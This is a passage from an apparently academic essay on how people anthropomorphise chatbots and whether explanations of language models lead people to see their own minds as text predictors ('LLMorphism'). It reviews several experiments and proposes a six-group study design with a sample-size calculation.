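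The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings below those of people who had watched nothing. For feelings and bodily sensations, this is weak evidence that explaining how a model works doesn't reduce anthropomorphism, because the ratings were already close to the minimum. In an online study of 975 people reported by the Sentience Institute, participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. The cognitive ratings averaged 4.60 across all the groups, so they had more room to fall, and the lack of any reduction there is stronger evidence. But it is hardly a mistake to believe that a language model can do computations or remember things, so there was little reason for a video to lower those ratings.

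The machine and tool videos did each make people feel more confident about getting a model to do what they wanted. In a second experiment in August 2025, with 604 people, viewers of the machine video were also more alert to bad answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model, Theta, half of whose replies contradicted themselves. Overall, people gave the same answer as Theta about 85% of the time when its reply was consistent and 62% when it was not. Viewers of the machine video agreed with its inconsistent replies 57% of the time. So an explanation can change how people use a system without changing how much of a mind they think it has.

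The companion video raised the ratings again in this second experiment. But its viewers gave lower cognitive ratings if they had worked through Theta's replies first (5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not), and ratings from viewers of the tool video dropped similarly. Half the replies were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so people had good reason to think less of Theta. Seeing a system fail may do more to correct a flattering comparison than hearing that the comparison is flawed, although Chen and colleagues did not test a plain warning.

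In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people read news stories that described the models in either human or computational terms, and found that the wording did not affect the mental capacities people attributed to the models. Participants rated ChatGPT higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not adults, and lower on experience than everything except robots. The most likely reason for the different results is the strength of the message. Stone varied the metaphors in a news story, whereas Chen and colleagues' companion video told viewers directly that a model develops empathy and compassion. Experiments that describe crime as a beast or a virus have produced similarly mixed results.

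### The opposite mapping

Capraro supports the blocking claim by citing an exploratory 2025 study in which Wood, Nuñez Castellar and IJsselsteijn examined how training in AI literacy affects anthropomorphism and trust in conversational AI. Whatever its results, that study can't show whether pointing out differences prevents LLMorphism, and neither can the experiments by Chen and colleagues or by Stone.

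In all three, the human mind is the source and the program is the target. The participants know what it is like to remember, intend and care, and the question is how much of this they carry over to a machine. LLMorphism runs in the opposite direction, which changes which differences matter. A language model's lack of a body counts heavily against the idea that it feels tired. The same difference matters to the idea that people speak by predicting words only if having a body gives people another way to produce sentences.

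Correcting anthropomorphism might encourage LLMorphism. The usual correction is to explain that a chatbot only predicts the next word, and this same simple causal account makes LLMorphism easy to infer. Someone who accepts it may stop seeing the chatbot as humanlike but begin to see themselves as similar to it.

Chen and colleagues' machine video shows how easily this could happen. To explain attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words in a text, the narrator gives viewers the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and asks what comes next and how they decided. The narrator suggests that they may have used the positive tone of "favorite" and the meaning of "summer", then says that attention in language models "works similarly". This is a sensible way to teach the idea, but it also has viewers examine their own thinking and match it, step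 by step, with a language model's.

The same video also points out a difference that could have the opposite effect. Like the other two videos, it says that models need hundreds of gigabytes of text, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A viewer could conclude that people must learn to talk in some other way, but the narrator doesn't draw that conclusion. Chen and colleagues asked only about language models, so nobody knows whether the video changed what viewers thought about their own speech. It would be easy to add a few questions about people to such a study, and the answers would show whether lessons that discourage anthropomorphism encourage LLMorphism.

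### Can an explanation change the response?

*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanations have much effect. Macrine argues that throughout human evolution, only living creatures with bodies and something at stake could hold a fluent, responsive conversation, so brains came to treat conversation as a reliable sign of such a creature. Language models are the first things to converse this way without a body, and people still respond as if to a living creature.

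Macrine's argument relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain weighs earlier expectations against new evidence. Macrine takes the expectation that a fluent speaker is a living agent to be extremely strong. Learning that a chatbot has no mind changes what people say when asked but, according to Macrine, not how their brains interpret the conversation as it happens. People may therefore know that a chatbot has no mind and still apologise to it, confide in it or feel reassured by it.

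Macrine concludes that labels, disclaimers and education will have "limited and transient effects", and that designers should change the signals instead. For example, a program could write "The model outputs..." instead of "I think...", or use text instead of a voice. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 participants in which adding a synthetic voice led people to attribute more human qualities to a system and to see its information as more accurate.

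The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but reports no new data. Participants would use two systems built on the same model, one that replies only in text and one that has a voice and speaks in the first person. The experimenters would tell participants that both are language models without consciousness and ask them to confirm that they understand. If the hypothesis is right, people will describe the two systems the same way but confide more in the one with the voice and be quicker to excuse its mistakes. It will count against the hypothesis if people's willingness to confide and excuse mistakes follows what they say they believe, or doesn't differ between the systems.

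This test would show that signals matter when beliefs are the same. It would not show that explanations have no effect, because everyone receives the same one. Testing that would require some participants to use the systems without a briefing. If they confided as much as the briefed participants, that would directly support Macrine's more pessimistic claim.

The evidence so far is harder to interpret than Macrine suggests. Several of the studies cited in support asked people directly whether AI has mental states or consciousness. Under the hypothesis, answers to such questions should follow explicit knowledge, so high ratings don't clearly show the automatic response. Chen and colleagues also found slightly lower cognitive ratings in August 2025 than in November 2024 (5.22 against 5.58). This doesn't fit well with Macrine's expectation that attributions grow as systems improve, although the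 groups were different people and the measure was again a questionnaire. But questionnaires may also miss automatic responses, since people are not always aware of attributing a mind to an AI agent (*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, 2024).

Even if Macrine is right, the blocking claim could still be true. The hypothesis is about the feeling that someone is there during a conversation, while LLMorphism is a belief about how human minds work. People form such a belief partly by reasoning, and they can state it, defend it and give it up, so by Macrine's own distinction an explanation can change it. The automatic response might even protect against LLMorphism, because someone who can't help sensing a mind behind a chatbot's words would find it hard to conclude that words need no mind behind them.

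### A direct test of the blocking claim

Capraro proposes experiments to test whether exposure to language models spreads LLMorphism, by measuring whether people become more likely to describe human thought as working like a language model. These experiments wouldn't test what stops it from spreading. Capraro also expects nurses, therapists and teachers of young children to be less drawn to the belief, because their work keeps showing them sides of human life that text can't capture. A survey could look for this pattern but couldn't show that the work caused it, because people who already see human beings that way may be more likely to choose those jobs.

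A direct test needs to vary the comparison and the difference separately. Everyone would first read the same fluent conversation with a chatbot. Half would then read a short, accurate account of how a model produces text one token at a time, ending with the remark that people produce sentences too. The other half would read something of the same length on an unrelated subject. Within each half, the experimenters would assign people at random to one of three further readings:

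- **A relevant difference.** Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke and can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes.
- **An irrelevant difference.** A language model runs on computer chips and can hold a vast number of conversations at once.
- **No difference.** The passage has nothing to do with minds or machines.

This gives six groups. The passage about stroke patients is useful because it blocks the inference that all human thought is text prediction, but not the one about speech. If it lowered belief in both, readers would probably have become more sceptical of the whole comparison without working out what the difference implies.

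The participants would first explain in their own words how people come up with sentences and how they think. Judges who did not know which passages anyone had read would score these answers. The participants would rate prepared statements only afterwards, because the statements might suggest the idea to them. Some statements should express the opposite view, to catch people who agree with everything. At least one should be a true statement that the comparison supports, such as that listeners often anticipate a speaker's next word, and a good intervention would not change how much people agree with it. People should also answer separately for themselves and for others, and use Kim and McGill's scale to rate how human an average person seems.

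The competing explanations predict different results among the people who read the comparison.

| Explanation | Effect of the passage on stroke patients | Effect of the passage on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-mapping | Less belief that all thought is text prediction, no change for speech | None |
| Assimilation and contrast | People seem more human if the passage sets them apart from machines | The same, and perhaps stronger |
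| General caution | Less agreement with every likeness, including the true one | The same |

The three groups who never read the comparison are included because the passage about stroke patients is itself evidence about human minds. It might make people doubt that thought is text prediction even if a chatbot had not suggested the idea. Blocking has occurred only if the passage lowers the belief *more* among people who read the comparison than among those who did not.

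Such a difference between differences takes many people to detect. Let δ be its size in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the conventional 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people. Kim and McGill's effects on how people see others were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. If reading the comparison raised LLMorphic belief by 0.3 and the relevant passage removed all of this, δ would be 0.3 and each group would need about 350 people, or 2,100 altogether. If the passage removed only half of the increase, the experiment would need four times as many. An experiment with 651 participants, as many as in Kim and McGill's largest study, could easily miss the effect, so finding no blocking would tell us very little.

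The researchers should also repeat the questions some weeks later, because the teaching experiments suggest that people may forget an analogy's limits sooner than its conclusions. A passage whose effect lasted only an afternoon would be little use to someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

Researchers might also find that people who read the comparison are no more inclined to LLMorphism than people who didn't, which would leave no effect for a disanalogy to block. That might mean that people don't readily draw the inference, or that years of using chatbots have already settled their views. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how common the belief was before the experiment, and nobody has yet measured that.
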